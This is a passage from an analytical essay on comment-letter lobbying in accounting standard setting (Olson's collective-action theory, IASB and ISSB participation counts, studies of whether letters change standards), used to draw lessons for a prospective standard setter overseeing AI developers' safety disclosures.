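The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such groups often fail to act. Every user benefits from the letter, including those who did not pay for it, so each is better off letting others pay. In a group of thousands, nobody notices one missing contribution, and finding the members and collecting from them would cost far more than the letter. Developers are also tempted to let others pay, since a letter from one protects the other four. But a developer's own share of the benefit, $40,000, is twice the cost of the letter, so it writes whether or not the others do.

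*Accounting standards and Olson's theory of collective action* (Lindahl, 1987) applied this argument to standard setting. Sutton had already noted that preparers form temporary alliances more easily than users because their economic interests are more alike.

Olson argued that large groups sometimes organise because associations attract members with benefits that only members get, such as training or insurance, and can then spend part of the fees on lobbying. A third of the British investment firms that Georgiou surveyed had worked through a trade association, more than had written letters themselves. But associations mainly represent people who already belong to one. Among 1,519 responses to the UK's accounting board in the 1990s, Gilfedder and O hOgartaigh found none from trade unions or consumer associations. People who might be harmed by an AI model, but who neither buy it nor invest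 in its developer, may have no association to write for them.

### Other reasons to write or keep quiet

Some people write, or don't, for reasons that have little to do with weighing the effort against the likely benefit. Weetman, Davie and Collins (1996), in *Lobbying on accounting issues*, interviewed 20 users of accounts in Britain, partly to learn why they had not sent letters. Only one could give a clear reason, which was that consensus depended on preparers and analysts did not expect to have influence. Others mentioned a tradition of not replying in writing. Analysts' low expectations may well be self-fulfilling, because a board that never hears from analysts has less reason to consider their views.

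Professional duty brings in some people whose own stake is small. Durocher and Fortin (2011), in *Practitioners' participation in the accounting standard-setting process*, studied accountants' intentions to take part in developing Canadian standards for private companies, using expectancy theory, which holds that people make an effort if they expect it to succeed and value the result. Accounting firms and professional bodies are among the most regular letter writers, according to Kabir. But duty is hard to separate from self-interest. Bamber and McMeeking (2015), in *An examination of international accounting standard-setting due process*, note that many researchers have argued that the largest firms favour complicated rules because these bring in more audit fees. Ideas about professional roles can also discourage participation, however. Georgiou cites Canadian interviews in which users who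 saw standard setting as the accountants' job were less inclined to take part.

Sutton's formula can also include the cost of damage to a company's reputation, though outsiders rarely see that cost. In the example, a letter earns the developer an expected $20,000 after costs. If publicly opposing a safety disclosure would cost the developer more than that in lost customers or unhappy staff, signing a letter would leave it worse off. It may still ask an association to write one, or talk to board members privately. Procházka adds that a company may deliberately let a minor standard pass to strengthen its position on one that matters more to it.

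A company can also bypass the board and appeal to politicians. Zeff's (2025) monograph *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* covers companies and others who did this in the United States, in Britain and at the IASB. The seminar paper *Accounting standard setting* argues that such appeals also have drawbacks for the company, because they may signal that it is not committed to transparency and they weaken a private standard setter that it would generally prefer to keep. Since companies can lobby this way, a published record with no letters from developers would be weak evidence that developers had not tried to influence the board.

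The model's most serious simplification, at least for anyone designing a consultation, is that it includes only the pressure a letter puts on the board, not the information in it. Boards also read letters for information. Kabir lists warnings about unintended consequences first among the benefits of participation, because they let the IASB repair a requirement before companies have to apply it. Suppose one of the five developers opposes the rule, but its letter shows that a simpler format would halve the cost and serve users just as well. The net benefit then rises from $30 million to $40 million.

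Discounting letters simply because preparers wrote them would be a mistake, though an AI developer has little reason to volunteer that compliance would be cheap.

### Who is heard, how the process runs and what comes out

A board could in principle reach the right answer about the rule without any letters from users, but it would still have to persuade people to accept that answer. Political scientists distinguish three grounds for acceptance: who gets a hearing (input legitimacy), how fairly and openly the process runs between the hearing and the decision (throughput legitimacy), and how good the results are (output legitimacy).

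Schmidt (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argues that a good procedure (throughput) cannot compensate for low participation (input) or bad results (output), although a faulty procedure can cast doubt on both. People often assume that input and output, by contrast, can make up for each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, or popular consent excuses bad results.

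The example fits this view rather well. The standard setter could allow 120 days for comment, publish all five letters, debate them on camera and explain its decision at length, and nobody could fault its procedure. But if it then dropped the rule, it would have given up $30 million after hearing from only five of the 10,005 parties. More of the same procedure would not have helped, because only those five found it worthwhile to write.

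Richardson and Eberlein (2011) argue in *Legitimating Transnational Standard-Setting* that the IASB first based its credibility on technical competence and independence, then relied increasingly on due process. They compare the board's procedures with those of the American and British standard setters and with an ideal model of procedural legitimacy. They also find that the board faces competing ideas of what would make it legitimate.

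The board's constitution changed in the same direction. According to Kabir, the founders made technical expertise the foremost qualification for members because FASB and the SEC insisted on it. Europeans objected to the number of members from English-speaking countries and to weak oversight. In 2005, the trustees replaced technical expertise with professional competence and practical experience, and raised the number of votes needed for a standard from eight to nine. In 2009, they added a required geographical mix. The response to European pressure also included feedback statements and effects analyses, introduced after reviews of the constitution. The SEC's staff meanwhile pressed for the board's independence, so the trustees had to satisfy two powerful groups that disagreed about how much control there should be over the board.

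The board still puts results first in its written reasons. Disclosure Hub's *The IASB’s construction of legitimacy* (2025) quotes Simon Thies's study of the reasons the board published with four standards and its conceptual framework. Thies found that the IASB mostly appeals to the presumed needs of users and preparers, and rarely mentions its many consultative bodies. The board also describes how common a view was, so an objector has to argue against "many" or "most" respondents. In the example, the standard setter could truthfully write that every respondent opposed the rule.

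### Due process as display

Some critics think that consultation mainly gives authority to decisions experts have already made. The accounting scholar Timothy Fogarty wrote in 1994 (quoted by Bamber and McMeeking) that the genius of FASB's due process was to cultivate the belief that letters have some influence. On this view, the procedure works if the losers keep taking part, whether or not they ever change a decision. Fogarty and others have suggested that a standard setter may do best to keep everyone "optimally disgruntled".

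Young (2006), in *Making up users*, criticizes the board's other claim to authority, that its requirements meet users' needs. Standard setters often justify a requirement this way but rarely link it to specific evidence, and few people who actually read accounts take part in the process. An earlier critic whom Young cites proposed a different objective for financial statements, partly to spare FASB the embarrassment of users not taking part.

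Defenders reply that the IASB's authority never rested on letters alone. Two French critics, Burlaud and Colasse, had argued that the board lacked legitimacy and that politics had returned to standard setting as a result. Danjou and Walton (2012) pointed out in response that the leaders of the G20 countries, the European Commission and the European Parliament all supported the board, and that politics had never been absent. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody authorised the IASB, but it does little to address Fogarty's point, since governments can support a board that ignores the letters it receives. Kabir's conclusion that the IASB often amends its proposals after comment addresses that point more directly, and makes it hard to maintain that consultation is only for show.

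Young's criticism is harder to answer. A board that adopted the rule in the example would be siding with users who had not written against every letter it received, which is the behaviour Young distrusts. That would be right if users stood to gain $5,000 each, but wrong if they stood to gain $500. The board could appeal to users' needs in the same words in either case, so outsiders could judge its decision only if it had measured the benefit and published the result.

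## Who takes part: letter counts and surveys

Comment letters are public, so for decades researchers have been able to count them and test Sutton's prediction that companies write far more often than users. The prediction nearly always holds for accounting standards. It was much less accurate in 2022, when almost as many users as companies commented on the ISSB's proposals for its first two sustainability standards. Like sustainability reports, AI safety reports would have readers well outside the capital markets, so the sustainability result may be the better guide to them. That result depends a good deal, however, on who counts as a user.

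### Letters on accounting standards

*Formal Participation in the IASB's Due Process of Standard Setting* (Jorissen, Lybaert and colleagues, 2012) examined the letters the IASB received directly between 2002 and 2006. Preparers sent the most, followed by the accounting profession and other standard setters. All three groups wrote significantly more when a proposal would have a large effect on companies' reported figures. Users, stock exchanges and the exchanges' supervisors wrote more when the subject was disclosure.

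Users might therefore write more about AI safety reports, which consist of disclosures. But Kabir notes that preparers in the same study also wrote more about disclosure, which fits their worry about giving away commercial secrets. A disclosure rule may lead both groups to write more.

Larger samples show the same pattern. In *Constituents' Formal Participation in the IASB's Due Process*, Dobler and Knospe analysed 8,825 letters from 2006 to 2012 and again found that some groups were poorly represented. Kabir's review includes 25 studies of who takes part, and those that count users separately consistently find that users write much less than preparers, accountants and standard setters. Low interest in the IASB does not explain this, since the average consultation drew about 65 letters under its predecessor, the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), between 1995 and 2001, and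 about 101 under the IASB between 2001 and 2007. The number of countries represented rose from 58 to 81.

Georgiou collected most of the older figures below from other researchers' counts. The 2024 figures come from the IASB's *Feedback overview* (2024), a staff paper on a draft about business combinations (takeovers and mergers).

| Consultation | Letters | From users | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
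| FASB, first 100 standards | 13,369 | 239 | 1.8% |
| IASC, 14 exposure drafts, 1989–1992 | 764 | 26 | 3.4% |
| UK board, operating and financial review, early 1990s | 104 | 14 | 13.5% |
| IASB, 2002 to summer 2005 | 2,245 | 30 | 1.3% |
| IASB's interpretations committee, first 18 drafts | 714 | 34 | 4.8% |
| IASB, business combinations, 2024 | 137 | 8 | 5.8% |

The researchers did not all define "user" in the same way, so small differences between the rows mean little. Some totals also include several letters from the same writer. For example, five analysts' organisations sent all 26 user letters to the IASC.

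The UK consultation stands out, and it concerned a narrative report by management rather than the figures in the accounts, which fits the finding that users care more about disclosure. But the 2024 draft was also largely about disclosure. It would have made companies say what they hoped to achieve with their most important takeovers and, in later years, whether they had achieved it. Investors had asked for this information, yet users sent only eight letters. Preparers and their associations sent 56, or 41% of the total, accounting firms and professional bodies 29, national standard setters 26 and regulators ten.

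The staff also held 110 meetings during the comment period, 23 of them with users. Across letters and meetings, with each respondent counted once, users made up 25 of 199 respondents (12.6%). That was roughly double their share from letters alone, because the board sought them out. Preparers still made up 43%.

These proportions affect how a board reads its feedback. Almost all the users wanted to know how takeovers had turned out, while most of the preparers opposed putting this in the financial statements. The staff reported the two groups separately on that question. On others, such as the proposed size thresholds for deciding which takeovers a company must report on, they wrote only that "most respondents" disagreed. The staff explain that where they name no group, they saw no pattern in who held which view, but a pattern would have been hard to see with 25 users spread over a dozen questions.

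Groups other than preparers sometimes send the most comment letters. Accountants sent the most on the early drafts of the IASB's interpretations committee, which gives guidance on how to apply existing standards. National standard setters sent the most when the same committee considered cryptocurrencies. Few preparers commented on the IASB's system of digital tags for financial statements, perhaps because it was meant to help regulators. Companies seem to write when a proposal would change their own reports, and a rule on AI safety reports would certainly change what a frontier developer reports.

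### The first sustainability standards

The ISSB published its first two exposure drafts, one on sustainability disclosures in general and one on climate, on 31 March 2022 and took comments until 29 July. Kulik and Dobler (2023), in *Stakeholder participation in the ISSB's standard-setting process*, treated the two drafts as a single consultation because many people had answered both in one letter or sent the same letter twice. The website listed 1,435 letters. Kulik and Dobler excluded 295 duplicates and two files they could not obtain, which left 1,138 letters from 864 respondents. They also measured how much each respondent wrote, leaving out 107 who had not answered the board's questions.

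| Group | Respondents | Share | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparers | 222 | 25.7% | 4,655 |
| Users of financial statements | 199 | 23.0% | 4,449 |
| Accounting and sustainability professions | 114 | 13.2% | 5,571 |
| Non-profit, non-governmental and intergovernmental organisations | 90 | 10.4% | 4,841 |
| Regulators and standard setters | 82 | 9.5% | 7,963 |
| Individuals | 76 | 8.8% | 2,538 |
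| Academics | 46 | 5.3% | 5,439 |
| Others | 35 | 4.1% | 5,833 |

Preparers slightly outnumbered users, but neither this difference nor the difference in how much they wrote was statistically significant. If the 90 non-profit and similar organisations also count as users, users outnumber preparers by 289 to 222.

How reliable this result is depends on how respondents are classified. Only 99 of the 199 users were investors. Another 54 were firms offering services in sustainable finance and responsible investment, and some of these presumably stood to gain new business from the standards. If only investors are counted as users, preparers outnumber them by more than two to one. However, Kulik and Dobler followed earlier studies in treating banks, insurers and their associations as preparers, although a bank also reads other companies' reports when it lends to them. Reclassifying those 57 respondents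 as users would give 256 users and 165 preparers. The same letters can therefore be used to show that preparers outnumber users or the reverse. Kulik and Dobler are also concerned that investors, for whom the ISSB writes its standards, made up just 11.5% of respondents.

They suggest that some companies held back because they did not know which rules would apply to them, as the European Union and the SEC were also working on rules. Others already reported under frameworks from organisations that the ISSB had absorbed, so they expected little change. Neither reason would hold back a frontier developer for long, because it would know from the first draft that the rules would cover it.

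An earlier consultation showed a similar pattern. In 2011 the International Integrated Reporting Council, which promoted reports combining financial and other information, issued a discussion paper called *Towards Integrated Reporting*. Reuter and Messner (2015), whose results Kulik and Dobler summarise, studied 214 letters about it. Preparers sent about 21% of them. That was more than users sent under a narrow definition, but not when users included non-governmental and non-profit organisations. When the council later consulted on a draft of its framework, preparers' share rose to about a third, according to Setia and colleagues (2022). The two studies may have classified respondents differently, but it would make sense for companies to pay more attention once there was a text they might have to follow.

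The ISSB also offered a questionnaire as an alternative to a free-form letter, and received 232 of its 1,138 responses that way. Most of the individuals who responded used the questionnaire. They wrote about half as much as the average respondent, but many of them might not have responded without it.

### Missing companies and countries

Even among preparers, few companies send comment letters. Those that wrote to the IASB between 2002 and 2006 were larger and more profitable than those that did not. Mellado and Parte (2017), one of the studies in Kabir's review, followed listed non-financial companies through three consultations on leases. Larger, older and more profitable companies wrote more often. Of the companies that wrote, 58% did so only once and 12% responded to all three consultations.

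For the sustainability drafts, Kulik and Dobler found no such gap. They called a company large if it appeared in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's biggest listed companies. Of the 127 individual companies that responded, 68 were on the list and 59 were not. They take this as a good sign for the ISSB's legitimacy, which seems too generous. About one in 30 of the 2,000 companies on the list responded, whereas the other 59 came from a pool of tens of thousands of other listed companies, plus private ones. Small companies were therefore far less likely to respond than large ones, and those that did wrote about half as much (3,056 words on average, against 5,806).

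Responses are just as uneven by geography. Respondents to the ISSB came from 62 jurisdictions, but more than half of those with an identifiable home country were in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Of the 864, 30 came from Africa and 31 from South America. Several Pacific island states, which have more reason than most to care about climate disclosure, sent no response. In Burkina Faso, Kenya and Rwanda, the only respondents were standard setters or other public bodies. The 2024 draft on business combinations drew seven letters from Africa and 51 from Europe.

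Money explains part of this, since more respondents came from richer countries. Habit and language seem to matter as well. During the IASB's work on leases, the United Kingdom sent 184 letters, Germany 57, France 44 and Japan 32. Canada and Australia, with smaller economies than any of these, sent 81 and 59. Countries where a private body already sets accounting standards are used to being asked for comments, and Kulik and Dobler found that they supplied about 20 respondents each to the ISSB, compared with fewer than four from other countries. Developing countries sent far fewer letters than developed ones on the discussion paper for the IASB's standard for small and medium-sized companies, even though such companies matter a great deal in developing countries.

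### The 24 student letters

Ravlic's *Gathering stakeholder feedback on accounting standards* reports that the IASB received 193 letters in a consultation on goodwill and impairment. Of these, 24 were students' coursework, and the board's staff used nothing from them in their analysis. Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify, and impairment is the write-down when the goodwill turns out to be worth less. The consultation was on the discussion paper *Business Combinations—Disclosures, Goodwill and Impairment*, published in March 2020 (IASB, *Due process and permission to begin the balloting process*, 2023). The 2024 draft on takeovers came out of the same project.

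Nothing suggests that the students were trying to mislead anyone, but they sent 24 letters, about one in eight. That was as many as all the preparer associations combined and one more than individual companies sent. Someone who counted the letters without reading them might have reported a surge of interest from the public or from universities. The 2023 staff paper still gives the official total as 193 and does not mention the coursework.

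Leaving the letters out was probably sensible, but it is slightly at odds with the principle that a board weighs letters by the strength of their analysis, since students can make good arguments too. The staff could have read the 24 letters for new points, excluded them from the tallies of opinion, and noted the exclusion wherever they gave the total.

### What investors and companies say about taking part

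Surveys can reach people who never send comment letters. In June 2006 Georgiou sent a questionnaire to 312 British investment management firms, asking what they had done to influence the IASB since 2001. Of the 69 firms that gave usable replies, 14 (20%) had sent a comment letter, but 31 (45%) had taken part in some way, most commonly through a trade association. Eleven firms had commented in the media, ten had met board members privately, and eight had staff on one of the board's working groups.

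Firms that had taken part were probably more willing to fill in the questionnaire. If none of the 243 firms that did not reply had ever taken part, the share taking part would be about 10% and the share writing letters 4.5%. Most investment firms would then not have taken part at all, but more than twice as many would have taken part as wrote letters.

According to Kabir, Allini and colleagues (2018) found something similar when they surveyed financial analysts. The analysts mostly took part through consultative groups, round tables and discussion forums. They also regularly met board members, staff and securities regulators to suggest improvements to standards that were not yet under review. Analysts at brokers, who publish research for clients, did this more often than analysts who work for investment funds or assess credit.

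Georgiou also asked firms why they had not taken part. Cost, including time, was an important reason for 61% of those who answered, and 54% believed that other industry representatives had put their views adequately. Fewer said that they lacked expertise (31%), that the change would not affect their analysts (29%) or that the board would not have responded well (25%). Only 14% had not taken part because they thought the board would adopt their position anyway. The fact that investors did not comment on a draft is therefore weak evidence that they are content with it.

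Lack of expertise may matter less than some boards assume. In later interviews, investors told Georgiou that the conceptual style of the IASB's debates put them off. But Durocher and Fortin, in a 2021 study that Kabir cites, found that users who wrote letters made conceptual arguments themselves. This is weak evidence, because users who felt they lacked the expertise were unlikely to write. Better evidence comes from Cascino and colleagues (2021), who surveyed investment professionals in several countries and found that they knew the concepts well.

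Companies give a different explanation. Walter Mattli of Oxford and Tim Büthe of Duke surveyed 749 finance executives at listed companies in the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The journalist Carolyn Canham reported the results:

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Never comment on new or revised international standards | 28% | 40% |
| Always comment | 4% | 4% |
| Say companies stay out because comments have no effect | 77% | 89% |
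| Know of a draft by the time the exposure draft is open for comment | 56% | 67% |
| Know of a standard before its final adoption | 78% | 84% |

The American companies commented more than the European ones, which is a little surprising because only 18% of the Americans used international standards for any of their reporting. About a third of the European companies and 44% of the American ones did not usually know about a draft while they could still comment on it. Overwhelming majorities said early involvement was essential, and more than half said that by the time they heard of a project, it was too late to have much influence.

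Investors mainly complain about the cost of commenting, while companies mainly complain that it is pointless. In an earlier survey by Georgiou, which asked British companies about their national board, only 18% gave cost as an important reason for not taking part. The questionnaires differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the two groups seem to need different things. A short questionnaire would help investors who lack time, while companies that think nobody is listening would want to see what earlier letters had changed. Neither would help people who hear of a draft too late.

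### What the counts leave out

A letter from an association counts as one letter, whether it represents a dozen members or thousands. Similarly, a global accounting firm usually sends one letter for its whole network. Of the 222 preparers that responded to the ISSB, 95 were business coalitions or associations of banks and insurers. The IASB's staff put an association's letter in the same category as its members' letters. Britain's Investment Management Association sent the IASB five letters in 2006. Many of the firms in Georgiou's survey relied on trade associations, so a few such letters may express the views of much of an industry.

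Associations can also make a view look more popular than it is. Of the 14 investment firms that wrote letters, ten had also asked a trade association to support their views or had helped to draft its response, so each of the ten could appear in the record twice. A company's view might appear a third time if its auditor agrees with it. Belgian companies told researchers that they often passed their views to auditors and industry bodies instead of writing letters themselves. Removing duplicate letters, as Kulik and Dobler did, does not remove this repetition, because an association normally puts its members' argument in its own words. Jorissen and colleagues found that those who wrote to both the IASB and the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, which advises the European Commission on the IASB's standards, often sent identical letters.

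Private contact is mostly unrecorded. A quarter of the British companies in another of Georgiou's surveys had arranged private meetings with members of the national board, while 14% of the investment firms had done so with members of the IASB. Analysts' organisations sent only 26 of those 764 letters to the IASC, yet historians of the committee describe analysts as very active in its discussions. To their credit, the IASB's staff published a tally of their 110 meetings in 2024, but it gives only the type of participant, not company names. It would also leave out phone calls to staff and conversations with board members at conferences.

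Kulik and Dobler defend letters as a reasonable proxy for participation in general. Georgiou's survey partly supports this, because firms that wrote letters were more likely to use other methods too. But 17 of the 31 active firms in his survey had written no letters. Letter counts are probably good enough to show that companies take part more than investors do, but much less reliable for measuring the size of the gap.

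Measuring the length of letters as well as counting them can mislead. When the IASB proposed to make companies treat employee stock options as an expense, many preparers answered only the question they cared about, and their answer was no. Giner and Arce (2012) found that the strongest opponents had therefore written the shortest letters. They also found that respondents who agreed with the board often gave no reasons, while those who disagreed usually did. A board that looks for arguments will therefore find more from objectors, even if most respondents are content with the proposal.

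In AI, a simple count could hide the influence of preparers instead of exaggerating it. If five of 300 respondents were frontier developers, they would account for less than 2% of the letters, and the record would look far more balanced than anything the IASB receives. But some of the other letters could come from the developers' investors, large customers, trade associations or researchers whose work they fund. Readers would need to know who paid for each letter to see this.

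## Whether comment letters change the final standard

Boards rarely adopt a draft unchanged. When the IASB turned its 2004 draft on disclosures about financial instruments (loans, shares, derivatives and similar contracts) into the standard IFRS 7, it changed 47 of the 50 paragraphs. Many respondents could therefore point to a change they had asked for. It is much harder to show that the board made the change because they asked, or that it accepts requests from some groups more readily than from others.

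More than forty years of research has not settled whether comment letters change the final standard. *Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board*, discussed below, reviews the earlier work. Some American researchers concluded that companies' letters were instrumental in changing FASB's proposals, while others found that letters had little effect and that FASB issued standards without consensus. In the IASB's consultation on employee stock options, most respondents opposed the board on three issues, and the board changed its position on only one.

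### Counting requests instead of letters

Older studies mostly treated a letter as a vote for or against the proposal. Bamber and McMeeking broke each letter on the 2004 draft into its separate comments and then worked in five steps:

1. They picked out the comments that asked for a change to the text, and set aside theoretical arguments and general remarks.
2. They graded each request as minor if it left the meaning alone, moderate if it sought clarification or guidance, and major if it sought something fundamental, such as deleting a requirement.
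3. They compared the draft with the final standard word by word and marked each request as accepted or rejected.
4. They searched the records of board and working group meetings to see whether the request had come up.
5. They compared each group's successes with the number it would have had if the board had treated all groups alike.

The last step uses a simple formula:

expected acceptances = the group's requests × (all accepted requests ÷ all requests)

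The 106 letters contained 2,343 comments, of which 475 were requests. The board accepted 211 of these requests, or 44%. It accepted 24 of the 79 requests from accounting firms, compared with the roughly 35 it would have accepted at the overall rate.

In a master's thesis, *Stakeholder and jurisdictional influence in IFRS standard setting*, Teixeira De Freitas (2019) applied the method to IFRS 10, the standard on when a company must include in its own accounts those of another company it controls. Teixeira De Freitas found 1,245 requests in 148 letters. The board accepted 780 of the requests, or 63%.

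| Group | IFRS 7: requests | IFRS 7: accepted | IFRS 10: requests | IFRS 10: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 11 | 55% | 613 | 63% |
| Preparers | 55 | 47% | 55 | 62% |
| Accounting firms | 79 | 30% | 117 | 62% |
| Regulators, professional and industry bodies | 330 | 47% | 460 | 62% |
| All | 475 | 44% | 1,245 | 63% |

For IFRS 7, accounting firms were the only group whose acceptance rate differed noticeably from the rest. The board accepted only seven of their 33 major requests, although it discussed their requests about as often as anyone else's. Senate staff had feared the opposite in 1976, when they described a standard setter controlled by the big firms. The board discussed 78% of preparers' requests, compared with 66% of all requests, but did not accept a significantly higher share of them.

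The accounting firms' disadvantage had disappeared by IFRS 10. According to the thesis's abstract, they had significantly less influence there too, but its tables show almost identical success rates for every group, and chance could easily produce the differences (p = 0.90).

The results by country are no more stable, and reading only one of these studies could give a mistaken view of how the IASB treats British requests. For IFRS 7, the board accepted 51% of American requests and 40% of British ones, and Bamber and McMeeking report some signs of a bias against the United Kingdom. But the overall differences between countries were not significant (p = 0.45), and a few of their dozens of narrower tests would have looked significant by chance. For IFRS 10, the differences between countries were significant, but British requests had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by American requests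 at 67%, those from the rest of Europe at 65%, and those from Australia and all other countries at 54%.

### What the request counts hide

The group labels in these studies can be misleading. Bamber and McMeeking put trade associations in the same category as regulators and professional bodies, so a request from the Japanese Bankers Association does not count as a preparer's request, even though the association represents banks, which prepare accounts. This mixed category accounted for 69% of requests on IFRS 7, so it may include a good deal of companies' influence.

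In the IFRS 10 study, users sent 77 of the 148 letters, far more than in almost any other study. Twenty of the users' letters asked the board to exempt investment entities from consolidation. This exemption would mainly help investment firms with their own accounts, so some of these "users" were probably writing as preparers.

The IASB rejected all 20 requests to exempt investment entities because it had moved the subject to a separate project, and Teixeira De Freitas records them as failures. But the board granted an exemption in October 2012. A study that compares one draft with one final standard will miss requests that the board grants a year or two later.

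Popular requests also inflate the figures. Seven respondents to the 2004 draft, among them Deloitte, the bankers' association and the German standard setter, asked the board to clarify the same paragraph about allowances for bad loans. The board made one clarification, which is recorded in the data as seven successes. These outcomes are not independent, because everyone who asks for the same change gets the same answer, but the usual statistical tests assume independence.

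The grades are a rough guide here, because the line between a moderate and a major request is a matter of judgement. For IFRS 7, the board accepted major requests about as often as moderate ones (44% and 43%). For IFRS 10, it accepted 66% of the moderate requests but only 16 of the 90 major ones, or 18%. Most of the influence on IFRS 10 thus consisted of clearer wording and extra guidance, which is hardly the kind of influence that worries people.

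### Negative tone and 70 decisions

Reading letters by hand limits a study to one or two standards. *Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board* used software to analyze 5,078 answers to 70 "Do you agree?" questions from 14 exposure drafts on financial instruments, which the IASB issued between 2002 and 2011. Four researchers, three of them senior chartered accountants, judged whether the board had gone ahead with each proposal, and found that it had dropped or changed 28 of the 70.

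The software searched for explicit agreement or disagreement and scored how negative the wording was. For the score, it used a standard list of negative words, minus those that merely named the subject, such as "loss" and "risk" in a letter about financial instruments. It also allowed for negation, so "we have no objections" did not count as a complaint.

The board was more likely to drop a proposal when comment letters used negative wording. Saying "we disagree" made no significant difference once the study controlled for tone, whereas explicit agreement lowered the chance of a proposal being dropped by roughly ten percentage points. The study attributes this to psychological reactance, the tendency to resist open pressure. A board may be more willing to listen to a list of practical problems than to outright disagreement. A simpler explanation is that respondents who describe problems give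 the board information it can use.

Tone had a small effect. Raising negativity from the average to one standard deviation above it increased the predicted chance of rejection from just over 40% to just under 45%. Timing had a much larger effect: the odds that the board would drop a proposal were about three times as high for drafts issued after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 as for earlier drafts, holding tone and the other measured factors constant.

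Even this small effect is less certain than it would be with 5,078 independent answers, because the answers relate to only 70 board decisions. If 100 people answer the same question and the board drops the proposal, the data contain 100 rejections that come from a single decision. The study's tests account for similarity between answers in the same letter, but not for the outcome shared by all answers to the same question, so they probably make the effect look a good deal more certain than it is.

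The same problem affects the result for banks, insurers and other financial firms, which supplied about a third of the answers. When an answer was clearly critical, the board was about ten percentage points less likely to drop the proposal if the critic came from the financial industry, and about 20 points more likely if the critic was a regulator, though the result for regulators is statistically weak. The study links the industry's poor record in the years after the crisis to a shift of power towards public bodies.

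But a bank and a regulator that criticise the same proposal get the same result. The financial industry can do worse only if a larger share of its criticism falls on proposals that the board keeps. Shields (2014) found in *International Accounting Standard Setting*, a doctoral thesis on largely the same letters, that the financial industry opposed the IASB's proposals more than any other major group did. An industry that objects to nearly everything will have a low success rate even if it gets what it most wants, while a regulator that objects only when it has a strong case will look powerful.

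The study also found that critics who gave money to the IASB's parent foundation had odds of success about a third higher than other critics. This is uncomfortable for the IASB, which has worked to make its funding more independent. The difference may have arisen because donors tend to be large organisations with good technical staff, but it is still a reason for a new standard setter to keep its funding independent of the companies it writes rules for.

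### Disclosure rules and American critics

Shields separated questions about classifying and measuring financial instruments from questions mainly about disclosure. Opposition from all the major groups made the board more likely to drop a proposal on classification and measurement, but only opposition from companies outside the financial industry had a significant effect on the disclosure questions.

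This finding should worry an AI standard setter most, because rules for AI safety reports would consist of disclosure requirements. However, I would not put much weight on it. Only 281 of the answers about disclosure came from those companies, and these again share a small number of outcomes. For IFRS 7, which deals entirely with disclosure, the board accepted preparers' requests at about the average rate. Both results can be true, because Shields measured how the strength of a group's opposition affected what happened to a proposal, whereas Bamber and McMeeking counted individual requests.

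Shields also found that strongly critical Americans were about 45 percentage points more likely than other strong critics to block a proposal (the thesis's conclusion gives 43%). This effect appears only among the 921 very critical answers. Across all the answers, American opposition had no more effect than European opposition. An advantage this large is hard to believe, but Americans may have had some advantage, since the IASB was trying at the time to bring its standards closer to FASB's.

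### Drafts that the board revised or stopped

If sending more letters gives respondents more power, the drafts that attract the most letters should be the most likely to be revised and reissued or abandoned. Procházka tested this on 46 exposure drafts from 2006 to 2014. Drafts that the IASB later revised and reissued, or stopped work on, had drawn 340 letters on average, compared with 107 for those it turned into standards. Procházka concludes that the board tends to give in when lobbying is massive.

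However, the average of 340 comes from only eight drafts, and two of them, revenue (986 letters) and leases (760), raise it sharply. The other six averaged 163. Minor amendments, which attract few letters and seldom fail, also lower the average for completed drafts. The 18 major drafts that the board completed averaged 146 letters, so outside revenue and leases, the troubled major drafts drew only slightly more letters than the successful ones.

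Those two projects would have changed the accounts of almost every large company. Changes that large were bound to attract letters and to be hard to get right the first time, so their size may explain both the number of letters and the need for a second draft. A revised draft also does not necessarily mean that the people who complained got what they wanted. The board reissued its revenue proposals, received another 357 letters and then completed the standard.

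A stopped project can also come back. One of the eight drafts dealt with rate regulation, which the IASB finally settled in IFRS 20 in 2026. Letters may therefore have delayed a rule by many years, which is very valuable to a company that dislikes it.

### Auditors and board members at FASB

The research on large auditors' letters to FASB is mainly about motives. In *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014) examined the letters that the largest firms sent between 1973 and 2006 to see whether the firms were protecting themselves from lawsuits and regulators or pleasing clients who wanted flexible rules. The evidence favours self-protection. In an earlier paper, they found that as the number of dominant firms fell from eight to four, the remaining firms became more likely to object that a proposal would make accounts less reliable.

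Auditors prefer figures they can check because they may face a lawsuit if they approve an estimate that turns out badly wrong. In *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors*, Allen and Ramanna (2015) argue that the big firms' concern for reliability contradicts the idea that they think themselves too big to fail, since firms that believed this would not care much about reliability. They also reject the view of auditors as stewards of the rules. This shows that a self-interested warning can still deserve attention, but not whether FASB did what the auditors wanted. Firms that audit AI safety reports would have the same motive to oppose disclosures they could not verify, such as a developer's estimate of how likely its model is to deceive people.

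Other influences shape a standard before anyone writes a comment letter. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting*, compared the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners with the kinds of standards FASB proposed. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant to investors' decisions but less reliable, partly because they favoured fair value. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party tended to do the opposite, but only when the analysis left out financial services experience. The results held when the researchers removed any single person from the data.

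This goes further than the evidence on dissenting votes, because it concerns what the board proposes. It is still a correlation among a small number of people. Someone may have appointed a former banker because the board already meant to move towards fair value. But if the pattern is even partly causal, one appointment could help an industry more than many letters, and a study that starts from the exposure draft would miss the effect.

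### When an accepted request is not influence

A board may accept a request simply because it is right. American respondents had a fairly high success rate with their requests on IFRS 7. Bamber and McMeeking point out that the United States already had similar disclosure rules, so these respondents knew from experience what would go wrong. Ignoring them to equalise success rates would have produced a worse standard.

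The ideal test would compare how the board treats the same request from different groups. The published record does not allow this, because when a bank and a university ask for the same change, the board makes one decision for both. Researchers could instead have independent experts grade the merit of requests that only one kind of respondent made, without telling the experts who sent them, but none of the studies described here does this. If companies' weak requests succeeded more often than other respondents' weak requests, that would be fairly good evidence of undue influence.

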